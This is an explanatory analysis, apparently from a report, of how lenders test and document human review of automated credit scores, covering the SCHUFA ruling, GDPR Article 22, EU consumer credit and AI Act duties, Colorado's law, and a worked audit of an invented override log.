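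The planted errors should include both wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals. An interviewee in ASU News recommended looking at how different types of errors change when people work with an algorithm, not just at overall accuracy. For example, reviewers might catch 18 of 20 wrongful approvals but only 4 of 20 wrongful refusals. The combined rate of 55% would not show how poorly they protect applicants from wrongful refusals.

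Reviewers may behave differently if they can recognize a planted file. Too many planted errors could also make them more alert than usual, and obvious errors would make their performance look better than it is. The lender should keep these files out of its real lending records and make sure nobody sends a letter to the former applicant.

Unfair decisions are harder to plant as test cases than factual mistakes because people may disagree about the right answer. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that EU discrimination law has relied more on context and judges' intuition than on statistics. This makes it hard to show that automation bias has improperly influenced a decision.

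A lender can avoid part of this problem with matched files. It sends copies of the same application to different reviewers and randomly gives each copy a man's or a woman's name. The lender doesn't need to know whether the application deserves a loan. If reviewers approve 70% of the files with a man's name and 55% of those with a woman's, and there are enough files to rule out chance, the lender has evidence of unequal treatment.

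### A judgment before the score

Another test is to ask reviewers to make a provisional decision before they see the score, as in the BancaMia trial, and to give a reason. The record would show how often reviewers agreed with the score independently and how often they changed their decision to match it.

Suppose reviewers' provisional decisions, made before they see the score, disagree with it on 100 of 1,000 files, and the reviewers then change their minds on 95 of those. The override log would show only five overrides, but the provisional decisions would show all 100 disagreements. Changing their minds is not necessarily a mistake, since the score may contain information they lacked. If the provisional decisions agree with the score on nearly every file, automation bias is a less likely explanation for a low override rate, unless reviewers have learned to guess the score and write down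 the answer they expect.

To measure how strongly the score influences reviewers, a lender can combine both tests. It would give many reviewers the same closed file and randomly show some a score of 670 and others 610. If 80% approve the file at 670 and 45% at 610, the displayed score has changed the approval rate by 35 percentage points. Comparing each reviewer's provisional and final decisions would show whether they had formed their own view before deferring to the score. The lender should use false scores only on closed files, because a live applicant could lose a loan as a result.

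## The SCHUFA ruling and the right to human review of a refusal

In the European Union, a lender can face legal trouble if its human reviewer merely repeats the automated score. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Its preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

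Software may still decide alone in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for a contract between the applicant and the lender.
- EU or national law authorizes it and protects the applicant's rights.
- The applicant has explicitly consented.

When a fully automated decision is necessary for a contract or based on the applicant's explicit consent, the applicant has the right to human intervention, to give their side and to contest the decision. National laws that authorise such decisions must provide at least the same rights.

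A lender can therefore use a score lawfully in two ways. It can automate the decision under one of the exceptions in Article 22 and have a person review it if the applicant asks, or it can have a person take part in every decision, so that Article 22 does not apply. The second way works only if the person has real influence on the result.

### How a score became a decision

The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to give her its data on her and to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but it treated the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added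 that its customers made the actual decisions.

The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

Article 22 has three conditions, and the judges found that the score met all of them:

1. There must be a decision. The judges read this word broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation.
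2. The decision must be based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software calculated the score from personal data, which was enough.
3. The decision must affect the person significantly. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases."

The judges concluded that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly." They also worried that the law would have a gap if only the bank's action counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculated it.

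Under the ruling, agencies may still produce credit scores, but an agency whose scores have this effect needs one of the three exceptions. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided one, because the relevant statute regulated the use of scores and not their calculation.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the ruling depends on a factual finding about how banks use the score. The same score could fall outside Article 22 if lenders treated it as one consideration among several. An agency's legal position therefore depends on how lenders use its scores, which it may not know.

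Authorities have since applied the article to other scores. In September 2025, Austria's data protection authority found that the credit agency KSV1870 had violated it by automatically calculating and passing on risk indicators, which an energy supplier used to turn a customer away, according to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*. A regional court in Bremen, Germany, awarded €1,000 to a man whose SCHUFA score had kept him from renting a home and getting insurance, as reported in IamExpat's *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules*.

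### What the ruling implies for reviewers

The Court of Justice ruled on the agency's calculation and did not examine what the banks' employees did. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* goes further, concluding that human involvement made no difference because employees followed the score in almost every case. This is a commentator's reading, but a lender would be unwise to ignore it. If an employee's signature were enough to avoid Article 22, a lender could base every decision on the score alone and have an employee sign it.

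The phrase "in almost all cases" describes something a lender can measure, namely the share of applicants with insufficient scores whom it refuses. The judges did not give a percentage. Take the bank from the OCC example, which had a review band of 190 to 210:

| Score | Applicants | Refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the band | 1,500 | 900 | 60% |
| Below 190 | 2,500 | 2,450 | 98% |

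Officers seem to exercise real judgment in the band, but below it the score looks decisive. The bank might therefore be outside Article 22 for applicants in the band and inside it for those below. The OCC's combined low-side override rate would not show this difference. High-side overrides would not help the bank here, because refusing applicants with good scores does not involve reviewing those with bad scores.

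A 98% refusal rate does not prove that the reviewers were passive, so the bank could still defend itself with evidence about the reviews.

### What makes a person's involvement meaningful

Under the European data protection authorities' guidelines on automated decisions, which predate the SCHUFA ruling, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the software's result without influencing it, the decision still counts as solely automated.

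The Colorado General Assembly put a similar test into statute with *Senate Bill 26-189*. The reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, be trained for the task, consider the available relevant primary evidence, and not "default to the system output." They must also have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limitations and the main factors behind it.

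Neither test sets a minimum time per file, but a reviewer can hardly consider evidence they have no time to read. The table lists some things an auditor could look for.

| Condition | Evidence that it is met | Evidence that it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Reviewers have reversed refusals on their own | Every reversal needs a sales or risk manager's consent |
| Competence | Reviewers have relevant training and catch planted errors | Reviewers cannot explain what lowers a score |
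| Access to the file | The system records that the reviewer opened the pay slips | The reviewer's screen displays only the score and a reason code |
| Time | Timestamps leave room to read the documents | One reviewer confirms 300 refusals in eight hours, or one every 96 seconds |

Short reviews are not always empty. BancaMia's credit committees decided quickly, but an officer had already collected the figures.

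An override log can help either side in a dispute. If it contains 60 approvals of applicants below the cutoff, each with a specific reason and a supporting document, the lender can use them to argue that its officers are free to disagree with the score. A log showing that officers confirmed 4,000 refusals in a row without an override would be evidence against the lender.

Setting a quota for overrides would be a mistake, because officers could meet it by reversing a few refusals at random. Reviewers would provide better evidence of meaningful review by recording a provisional decision before they see the score and giving written reasons when they confirm a refusal. The EU AI Act has separate logging duties.

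### Explaining the refusal

An applicant cannot contest a decision without knowing what it was based on. The Court of Justice addressed this in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Court of Justice of the European Union issued ruling in lawsuit*, the court ruled that people subject to automated credit assessments must get an explanation that allows them to understand and challenge the decision.

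The explanation has to cover the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to the person's data. Explaining how different data would have changed the result might satisfy this duty, but handing over a complicated formula would not. A lender with a cutoff of 650 could tell an applicant who scored 641 that she would have passed if her card debts had been €3,000 lower. If €3,000 of those debts belong to someone else, she would know to contest them. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. SCHUFA's blanket refusal to disclose its factors would be harder to defend after this ruling.

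Later that year, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to explain automated refusals of credit card applications. The authority described the case in an interim report on its fines for the year, published on September 30, according to Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000 Fine* (2025). The authority said the company made the decisions "ohne menschliches Eingreifen" (without human intervention). Datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that customers who asked for reasons received boilerplate.

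The refused applicants had good credit scores, according to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *ETid 2892*. A policy rule or a data error could explain why they were refused, but an applicant cannot tell which from a boilerplate explanation. The company needed a record of the rule or fact behind each refusal, and a human reviewer would have needed the same record to check the decision.

Berlin's authority had earlier fined a bank €300,000 for similarly failing to explain an automated credit card refusal, according to IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making*. Both fines were about transparency, so neither authority had to decide how much a human reviewer must contribute.

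### A wider right for consumer borrowers

The European Union's new Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), avoids much of the argument about whether a person took part in the decision. Under Article 18, the right to human intervention applies whenever the credit assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data." The provision does not include the word "solely", so a lender whose officers decide every case but consult a score still has to offer human intervention.

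The consumer may request and obtain three things:

- A clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision.
- A chance to give their own point of view.
- A review of both the assessment and the decision on the loan.

A lender that refuses credit must inform the consumer without delay. If it used automated processing, it must also tell the consumer about the right to human assessment and how to contest the decision.

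The article also limits what the reviewer can do. The lender may grant the loan only if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to repay as agreed, so a low-side override needs a reason connected with repayment, such as proof of a higher income, rather than sympathy. If the lender approves a loan because of a mistake in its assessment, it cannot later cancel the agreement on that ground unless the consumer knowingly withheld or falsified information, so a nervous reviewer may conclude that confirming the refusal is safer.

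The article requires lenders to document their assessment procedures and the financial information they used. It does not specify who should do the review, how quickly, or whether the reviewer must record reasons. In *Los derechos del consumidor*, Guillem Izquierdo doubts that these safeguards will help consumers much. The doubt seems justified because an employee who reruns the same score and sends the same answer could claim to have reviewed the decision.

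Member states had until November 20, 2025 to pass national laws implementing the directive and must apply them from November 20, 2026, so an applicant's rights in practice depend partly on the country. Muller noted in a presentation that Germany's draft bill included all the directive's duties on credit assessments but did not specify the duty to explain decisions. The directive does not cover mortgages, so applicants refused one still have to rely on the GDPR or mortgage law.

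### The UK and Colorado

The UK began with the same Article 22 but loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Lenders no longer generally need one of the three exceptions to automate a significant decision, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Lenders must tell applicants about the decision, let them comment and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling.

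A UK lender has less reason to add a nominal human reviewer, since it can usually automate credit decisions openly. But a nominal reviewer might still help it avoid the duty to offer a real review, so the problem in SCHUFA also exists in the UK.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the new act on May 14, 2026, and its main duties apply to decisions made from January 1, 2027. A lender must comply if an automated output "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Within 30 days of a refusal, the lender must describe the decision and the technology's role in it, and explain the applicant's rights. The applicant can correct inaccurate data and ask for human review and reconsideration, "to the extent commercially reasonable."

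| Law | When the right applies | What the applicant can get | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Software alone made a significant decision | Human intervention, a chance to comment and to contest | No right if a person took a meaningful part |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | The credit assessment involved automated processing | An explanation, a chance to comment and a review | Excludes mortgages and leaves details to national law |
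| UK act of 2025 | No person was meaningfully involved in a significant decision | Information, a chance to comment and to contest, human intervention | No right if a person took a meaningful part |
| Colorado act of 2026 | An automated output materially influenced a refusal | Correction of data, human review and reconsideration | Only if commercially reasonable |

In August, the Colorado Attorney General (2026) published draft rules that describe the review in unusual detail. The reviewer should, where feasible, be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. Managers may not steer the reviewer, who must be safe from retaliation. Automated decision technology may not assist in the review. The lender has 10 days to acknowledge a request and 45 days to answer it with reasons specific to the evidence.

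For each review, the lender would record the reviewer's identity, authority and training, the times, the evidence available, the result and a written justification. It would keep these records even when the reviewer confirms the refusal, which would fill the largest gap in an override log, but only for applicants who asked for a review.

One of the draft's examples is hard to reconcile with the statute, which tells reviewers to consider primary evidence and not to default to the software's output. A shopper asks for a review after a store refuses her a credit card. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly, sees that her credit score was below the threshold and confirms the refusal. According to the draft, the reviewer does not have to examine the underlying evidence. If a stranger's debts had lowered her score, the reviewer would still confirm the refusal. She would have to find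 the error herself and use her right to correct it, after which the lender would rerun the decision. The act gives her no right to correct the score itself.

The draft also treats a full reversal of a refusal as a sign that the review was meaningful, but a reviewer who decided at random would reverse many refusals.

A better idea in the draft is to presume that review is commercially reasonable when a refusal is "a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need." The lender could rebut the presumption by showing that a review is technically or financially impossible or could not change the result. The draft's examples involve housing, so a car buyer who would lose her job without the loan might not qualify.

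The attorney general revised the draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) reports that the rules were not final that day and that the revised version kept the 10-day and 45-day limits. The attorney general cannot enforce the act yet because of a court order that followed a lawsuit by the AI company xAI over the 2024 law. xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the final rules to request an injunction, and the order protects companies from enforcement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the judge rules on that request.

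### What lenders object to

In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, that the state had published no estimate of the rules' cost. He asked for at least 12 months to comply after the rules become final. In a newspaper column, *Clock is ticking on Colorado’s new AI rules*, Luitel (2026) compared the schedule to announcing a building code that takes effect in January and delivering the final book in December.

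The state has partly addressed concerns about cost. Under the August draft, the test of commercial reasonableness takes account of the company's size, the cost of the review and the availability of qualified reviewers. A company normally has 60 days to fix a fixable violation before the attorney general can sue. But the lender has to prove that a review would be unreasonable, and a small lender cannot be sure in advance how the attorney general will weigh the factors. That uncertainty may worry a small lender more than the cost of a few reviews. Fines can reach $20,000 per violation, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026).

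Crenshaw's best argument is against a presumption in the October draft. If a decision-maker has looked at an automated output about an applicant and the decision agrees with it, the state will presume that the output materially influenced the decision. He objects that the presumption would also cover a reviewer who reached the same conclusion independently, so the rule penalizes accurate tools. He is right that agreement does not prove influence, but the lender can rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review, such as the reviewer's provisional decision.

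He also wants the act to exclude fixed cutoff rules because they involve no discretion. Strangely, a lender that automatically refused everyone with a credit score below 580 might then owe no review, while one whose officers weighed the score against other evidence would owe one. The Court of Justice took the opposite approach in SCHUFA, applying the law because a low score led almost automatically to refusal.

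The technology trade group CCIA (2026) prefers California's narrower test, which covers technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. That test would exempt companies whose staff actually make the decisions, but it would bring back the European dispute over reviewers who only appear to decide. The privacy group EPIC complains in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that many industries are exempt and that individuals cannot sue. The Colorado legislature's budget for the state's law department assumes the act will require only 0.4 of a full-time employee.

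Delay is a bigger problem for applicants than for lenders. A review on request begins after the refusal, so it does not slow down other applications, but 45 days is a long time for someone who needs a car to get to work. The August draft would suspend an adverse decision during the review where possible. This could keep a tenant in her apartment, but suspending a loan refusal does not give the applicant any money.

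### Waiting for applicants to ask

Under all four laws in the table, the applicant has to start the review. Deposit Guaranty's new owner instead sent every refusal to a senior underwriter automatically, including refusals of applicants who did not know they could object or had given up.

The difference in cost and coverage can be large. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 people, 800 of them wrongly, and a review costs $100 and always finds the mistake. If 4% of those wrongly refused ask for a review, and 2% of the others do, the results are:

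| | Reviews | Cost | Refusals corrected | Cost per correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request | 216 | $21,600 | 32 | $675 |
| Automatic | 10,000 | $1,000,000 | 800 | $1,250 |

Review on request takes fewer reviews per correction because people with a good case are more likely to ask, but it leaves 768 wrongful refusals uncorrected. It would lose that advantage if people with a good case were less likely to ask, perhaps because they had little credit history and little experience with banks. A lender can compromise by reviewing every severe refusal and the rest only on request.

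The request rates in this example are invented, and the new laws may not produce real ones. Article 18 does not require lenders to report how many consumers ask for a review. From 2028, Colorado's attorney general must report to legislators every year on enforcement actions and opportunities to fix violations, but not on requests for review.

Even a lender that counts its own review requests can't assume that the reversal rate among them applies to all refusals. In the example, reviewers reverse 32 of 216 refusals, or about 15%, although only 8% of all refusals were wrong. To estimate the reversal rate for applicants who never asked for a review, the lender would have to send a random sample of their refusals to the same reviewers. At $100 each, 300 files would cost $30,000.

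## What the EU AI Act requires of credit-scoring logs and overseers

European law gives a refused applicant several ways to ask for human review, but a reviewer can check a decision only if the lender kept a record of it. The EU AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, requires companies to build credit-scoring systems that keep logs and that people can oversee. Most of these duties start on December 2, 2027. They clearly cover what the software does, but it is much less clear whether they require a lender to record what its officers do with the result.

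### Which credit scores are high-risk

The Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, many of which it lists in Annex III. Point 5(b) covers AI systems intended to evaluate the creditworthiness or establish the credit score of people, but not companies. According to the Act's preamble, these systems determine who can get money and services such as housing and electricity, and can perpetuate old patterns of discrimination.

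The Act also exempts systems that detect financial fraud. A model that detects stolen identities is exempt even if it stops a loan, although an honest applicant who sets off a false alarm needs a human reviewer as much as any other applicant. If a lender used its fraud model to refuse people because they seemed unlikely to repay, it would be assessing creditworthiness, so the exemption would not apply.

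Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, includes a further exemption in Article 6 for listed systems that do not materially influence a decision. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, and credit scoring nearly always counts as profiling because it uses personal data to evaluate someone's finances. A lender therefore cannot avoid the Act by having officers make the final decisions, as it can with Article 22 of the GDPR.

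The Act applies only to software that infers from its input how to produce an output. A fixed rule against lending to people with recent bankruptcies probably does not qualify. A two-page scorecard is harder to classify, because someone derived the points from data but the finished score is simple addition. The European Commission had to publish guidelines on high-risk systems by February 2, 2026, but they were still a draft in June, when O'Connor discussed their significant implications for lenders in *High risk AI in financial services*.

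### The bank, the vendor and the credit agency

A "provider" develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it or puts it to use under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system under its authority.

| Arrangement | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| A bank builds and uses its own score | The bank | The bank |
| A bank runs a model licensed from a software company | The software company | The bank |
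| A bank buys only the finished score from a credit agency | The agency | Unclear, because the agency runs the system and the bank uses the result |

A bank becomes the provider of a licensed model if it puts its own name on the model or substantially modifies it. Choosing a cutoff should not count as a substantial modification if the software company expected the bank to choose one. Retraining the model on the bank's own loans might count if the company had not planned for the retraining and it affects whether the model complies with the Act.

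The uncertainty about purchased scores matters mostly for small lenders. A large bank usually feeds the agency's score into its own model, so it is both provider and deployer of that second system. A small lender that only compares the purchased score with a cutoff could argue that it deploys no AI system. If that argument held, its officers would have no duties under the Act, even though they are the only people who see the applicant's file.

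### What the system must record

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must help people identify risks and substantial changes, follow the system's performance after its release, and monitor its operation. The provider's instructions must explain how to collect, store and interpret the log.

The Act does not list what a credit-scoring log must contain. *Article 12*, in the European Commission's online copy, sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition. Those systems must record who verified a match.

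For the invented lender with a cutoff of 650, the requirement might apply as follows.

| Event | Does Article 12 require a record? |
|---|---|
| The software scores an applicant at 641 | Yes |
| An officer lowers the applicant's debts on the form and asks for a new score | Yes for the second scoring, but probably not for the officer's reason |
| The officer approves the loan with a button in the scoring software | Probably, if the approval reverses the system's output |
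| The officer approves the loan in a separate program and writes down a reason | Probably not, though some commentators would say yes |

Even a log of system events could reveal some human misconduct. An Article 12 log should include every attempt to score an application, because each attempt is a new run of the system. Such a log would have exposed the officers at the European bank who retyped applications until they passed.

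### What overseers must be able to do

Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people who oversee it can:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide in any particular situation to disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

The bank, as deployer, must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A bank that forbade every override would find it hard to comply, though it could let only a few senior employees override decisions.

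The Act gives overseers the power to reverse a score but does not require them to review every application. A lender could automate its refusals and still comply with Article 14 if a competent person could intervene. The GDPR and consumer credit law determine whether an applicant can demand human intervention.

The provision on automation bias is weak because it requires only that overseers be aware of the risk. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals followed a biased model as often as a fair one despite a warning.

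Before first using a credit-scoring system, a lender must also assess its effects on fundamental rights and send the results to the supervising authority. The assessment describes the human oversight and the arrangements for complaints. The authority can learn from it how overrides are supposed to work, but not how often officers make them.

### Does every override need a record and a reason?

On a narrow reading, Article 12 covers only the software. It requires "automatic recording of events" and aims to make "the functioning" of the AI system traceable. An officer's decision in another program is neither automatic nor part of how the score functions. The rule for biometric systems supports this reading, since legislators required a record of the people involved there but not for credit. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, similarly recommends logs of the model's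 outputs, identifiers for its data and a way to reconstruct how it was built.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough to comply when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over roles or from poor oversight. The purposes of Article 12 lend this some support. For example, if officers reverse half of the refusals for self-employed applicants, the score may be misjudging that group, and a log without the reversals would not help anyone identify the problem.

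The narrow reading fits the wording better. The Act requires a system that people can override, but it doesn't explicitly require a record of each override or the reason for it. The broad reading better describes what an auditor needs. It is also stronger when the override button is part of the scoring system, because pressing it is then an event in that system. The odd result is that a bank could reduce what it must log by moving the button to another program.

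The disagreement also affects who can see the records. Under the 2026 amendments, a national body that enforces discrimination law can go through the supervising authority to get documents created or maintained under the Act. The authority may request them from the bank. If the Act doesn't require an override log, the bank could argue that this power doesn't cover the log.

Such a body could find an ethnic pattern in overrides only if it also knew applicants' ethnicity, which European lenders generally do not record. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the amendments, lets deployers of high-risk systems process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. According to its preamble, bias can result from a deployer's own actions, which might include its officers' overrides.

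An AI tool that a bank uses to find suspicious overrides could also be high-risk, because Annex III covers systems that monitor and evaluate employees' performance.

### How long the logs must last

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the automatically generated logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. If a software company hosts the model and its logs, the bank may have no logs of its own to keep, so it should secure access in the contract.

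Keeping the log for six months is too short for judging overrides, because it could be deleted long before the bank knows how the loans turned out. The Act's reference to the system's purpose is a good argument for keeping the log longer, but the GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary.

Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs as part of their existing records under financial services law. The Act does not specify whether a shorter period in that law would replace the six-month minimum.

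### Do banking rules already cover this?

If these institutions follow the governance rules in financial services law, the Act also automatically treats them as meeting the deployer's duty to monitor the system and most of the provider's duty to have a quality management system. A credit agency that is not subject to those rules gets neither benefit.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that coordinates bank supervision, compared the Act with banking and payments law in November 2025. It found no significant contradictions and no immediate need for new or revised guidelines, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA factsheet AI Act implications for the EU banking and payments sector* (2025). The EBA planned to promote a common approach among supervisors in 2026 and 2027.

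Banking law is stricter than the AI Act about tracking overrides. Under Article 172 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses must document each override of a borrower's risk grade and who was responsible. They must also analyze how the affected loans perform, both overall and for each person who made overrides. This is close to the tracking report that the OCC recommended in 1997.

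But that rule covers loans on the bank's books, so it does not help find applicants whom an officer wrongly refused. It also does not apply to non-bank lenders or to banks that use the standard formulas for their capital.

The law firm Hogan Lovells rightly argues in *AI regulation in financial services* that a bank that complies with banking law does not automatically comply with the AI Act, even if the two don't contradict each other. The EBA noted that the Act does not let banks meet its requirements for human oversight, data governance or cybersecurity simply by following financial law, even where that law already has extensive requirements. A bank can reuse its existing records and procedures, but it still has to show that its overseers can reverse a score and have the training to know when they should.

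### The right to an explanation

Article 86 lets a person ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide one. The Consumer Credit Directive already does so for most consumer loans. Article 86 is more useful for a mortgage applicant whose file went to an officer, because that applicant may have no right to an explanation under either the directive or the GDPR.

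Article 86 may give applicants no right to an explanation when an officer refused them despite a good score, even if the officer acted on a hunch. The article covers decisions taken "on the basis of the output" of the system, and a lender could say that the officer rejected the output. When a refusal followed the score, the bank needs some record of the officer's reasons to describe the main elements of the decision. Approvals below the cutoff don't create the same need for records, since successful applicants rarely ask for an explanation.

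### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk duties for credit scoring were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the amending law postponed them by 16 months, mainly because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late.

Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the amending law did not postpone, so an applicant could argue that the right to an explanation has applied since August 2026. The lender probably has the better case, because the provisions that classify a credit score as high-risk do not apply yet.

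The Act will cover a system already in use before December 2, 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Private lenders have no final deadline for bringing older systems into compliance, so a lender that introduces a score in November 2027 could avoid these duties for as long as it doesn't change the design significantly. The lender will then have a reason not to fix the score if overrides later show that it is missing something important.

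### Standards for AI logs

Technical standards could make the logging duty more concrete. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 describes capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events in AI systems. In June 2026, ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* listed the standard as in the final steps of production, which take up to seven weeks. But StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still listed it as a final draft in September, and there is no clear sign that ISO had published it by December.

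A separate European draft standard, prEN 18229-1, is tied directly to the AI Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes both drafts as serving Article 12. The European draft is mainly for organizations that supply AI systems or put them into service. It covers all industries, so it is unlikely to list acceptable reasons for approving a loan below the cutoff. It entered its formal comment stage on May 28, 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* gives a planned publication date of May 30, 2027. If the standards bodies meet that date, providers will have about six months to adapt their logs before the duties begin.

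## Auditing a lender from its override log

Neither the EU AI Act nor the current US guidance on models specifies what an override log should contain. An example with an invented lender and invented figures can show what an auditor needs from one. The lender makes home improvement loans secured by the borrower's house and collects each applicant's race for its reports to the government. Its cutoff score is 210, and officers decide applications that score from 190 to just under 210. Below 190, the software refuses the application unless an officer takes up the file and a senior reviewer agrees to approve it. In one year, 4,000 applicants scored below 210, and the lender approved 650 of them.

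### One complete entry

This entry records one of those 650 approvals.

| Field | Entry | Audit question |
|---|---|---|
| Application and model | No. 26-03118, scorecard version 4.2 | Which version of the model produced the score? |
| Inputs as scored | Income $3,900 a month, debts $21,500, 14 months in job, two late payments; only one attempt | Did anyone change the figures to get a better score? |
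| Score and cutoff | 186, cutoff 210 | Is this an override, and how far is the score from the cutoff? |
| Route | Below the band; officer took up the file at the applicant's request | Why did a person see this file? |
| Recommendation | Refuse | What would have happened without a person? |
| Decider | Officer 27 | Does one officer account for a pattern? |
| Time | March 3, 2026: opened 10:42, reason entered 11:05, officer's decision 11:06 | Was there time to read the file, and did the reason come before the decision? |
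| Information added | Statements showing average deposits of $31,000 at the bank since 2024 | What did the officer use that the score leaves out? |
| Reason code and free text | I-02, deposits with the bank. "Deposits are more than twice the loan. Both late payments fell in the same month." | Would the same reason justify approving other applicants? |
| Senior reviewer | Manager 4 read the statements and agreed at 14:20 | Did someone with authority check the decision? |
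| Final decision | Approved, $12,000 at the standard rate | Did the applicant get the usual terms? |
| Notice sent | Approval letter, March 4 | Did the applicant hear in time and, after a refusal, get the real reasons? |

The model version matters because a score of 186 may mean something different after the lender changes its scorecard. The record of inputs and attempts guards against officers who retype applications until they pass, as some did at the European bank.

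The lender keeps the applicant's race out of the log entry and in a separate file, linked by application number, so that an auditor can use it but an officer cannot see it. According to CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention*, a creditor may keep such information to monitor its compliance with the law, but may use it to evaluate applications only where Regulation B permits.

### Comparing two groups

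The auditor compares approvals for two racial groups, A and B.

| Score | Group A approved | Group B approved |
|---|---|---|
| All below 210 | 490 of 2,800 (17.5%) | 160 of 1,200 (13.3%) |
| 190 to just under 210 | 450 of 1,125 (40%) | 150 of 375 (40%) |
| Below 190 | 40 of 1,675 (2.4%) | 10 of 825 (1.2%) |

Overall, the approval rates differ by 4.2 percentage points. To judge whether this could be chance, the auditor divides the difference by its standard error, which measures how much such differences usually vary:

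z = (pA − pB) / √[p(1 − p)(1/nA + 1/nB)]

Here pA and pB are the two approval rates, nA and nB are the numbers of applicants, and p is the combined rate, 16.25%. The standard error is about 1.27 percentage points, so z is about 3.3. If approval had nothing to do with group, a gap this large in either direction would occur in about 1 in 1,000 audits.

Inside the band, officers approved 40% of each group. Group A's overall rate was higher mainly because 40% of its applicants were in the band, compared with 31% of group B's. If the lender had approved exactly 40% in the band and 2% below it in both groups, the overall rates would still have been 17.3% and 13.9%, so the difference in the groups' scores accounts for about 3.4 points of the 4.2-point gap. An auditor whose log had no scores could not see this and might report that officers favored group A.

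The rest came from the applicants below 190, where z is about 2.0, which is borderline, and about 1.8 after the usual correction for small counts. At equal rates, group B would have received 16 or 17 of the 50 approvals instead of 10. A difference of six or seven loans is too small to settle statistically, so the auditor should read the 50 files.

The auditor should read the refusals as well as the approvals. Suppose 18 of group A's 40 approvals cite large deposits. The auditor should then search the 815 refused applicants from group B for people with similar scores and deposits. If there are a dozen, the route field may help explain why they were refused. Perhaps officers reviewed files when applicants asked, and told mostly group A applicants that they could ask.

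The equal rates in the band also need a closer look, because a band 20 points wide can hide a difference between the groups. The figures below are consistent with the 40% rate for both groups.

| Score | Group A approved | Group B approved |
|---|---|---|
| 200 to just under 210 | 275 of 500 (55%) | 130 of 275 (47%) |
| 190 to just under 200 | 175 of 625 (28%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

In this version, group B's applicants had better scores within the band but were less likely to be approved at either level. The auditor should choose such splits in advance, because someone who tries 20 of them can expect about one to give a z above 2 by chance.

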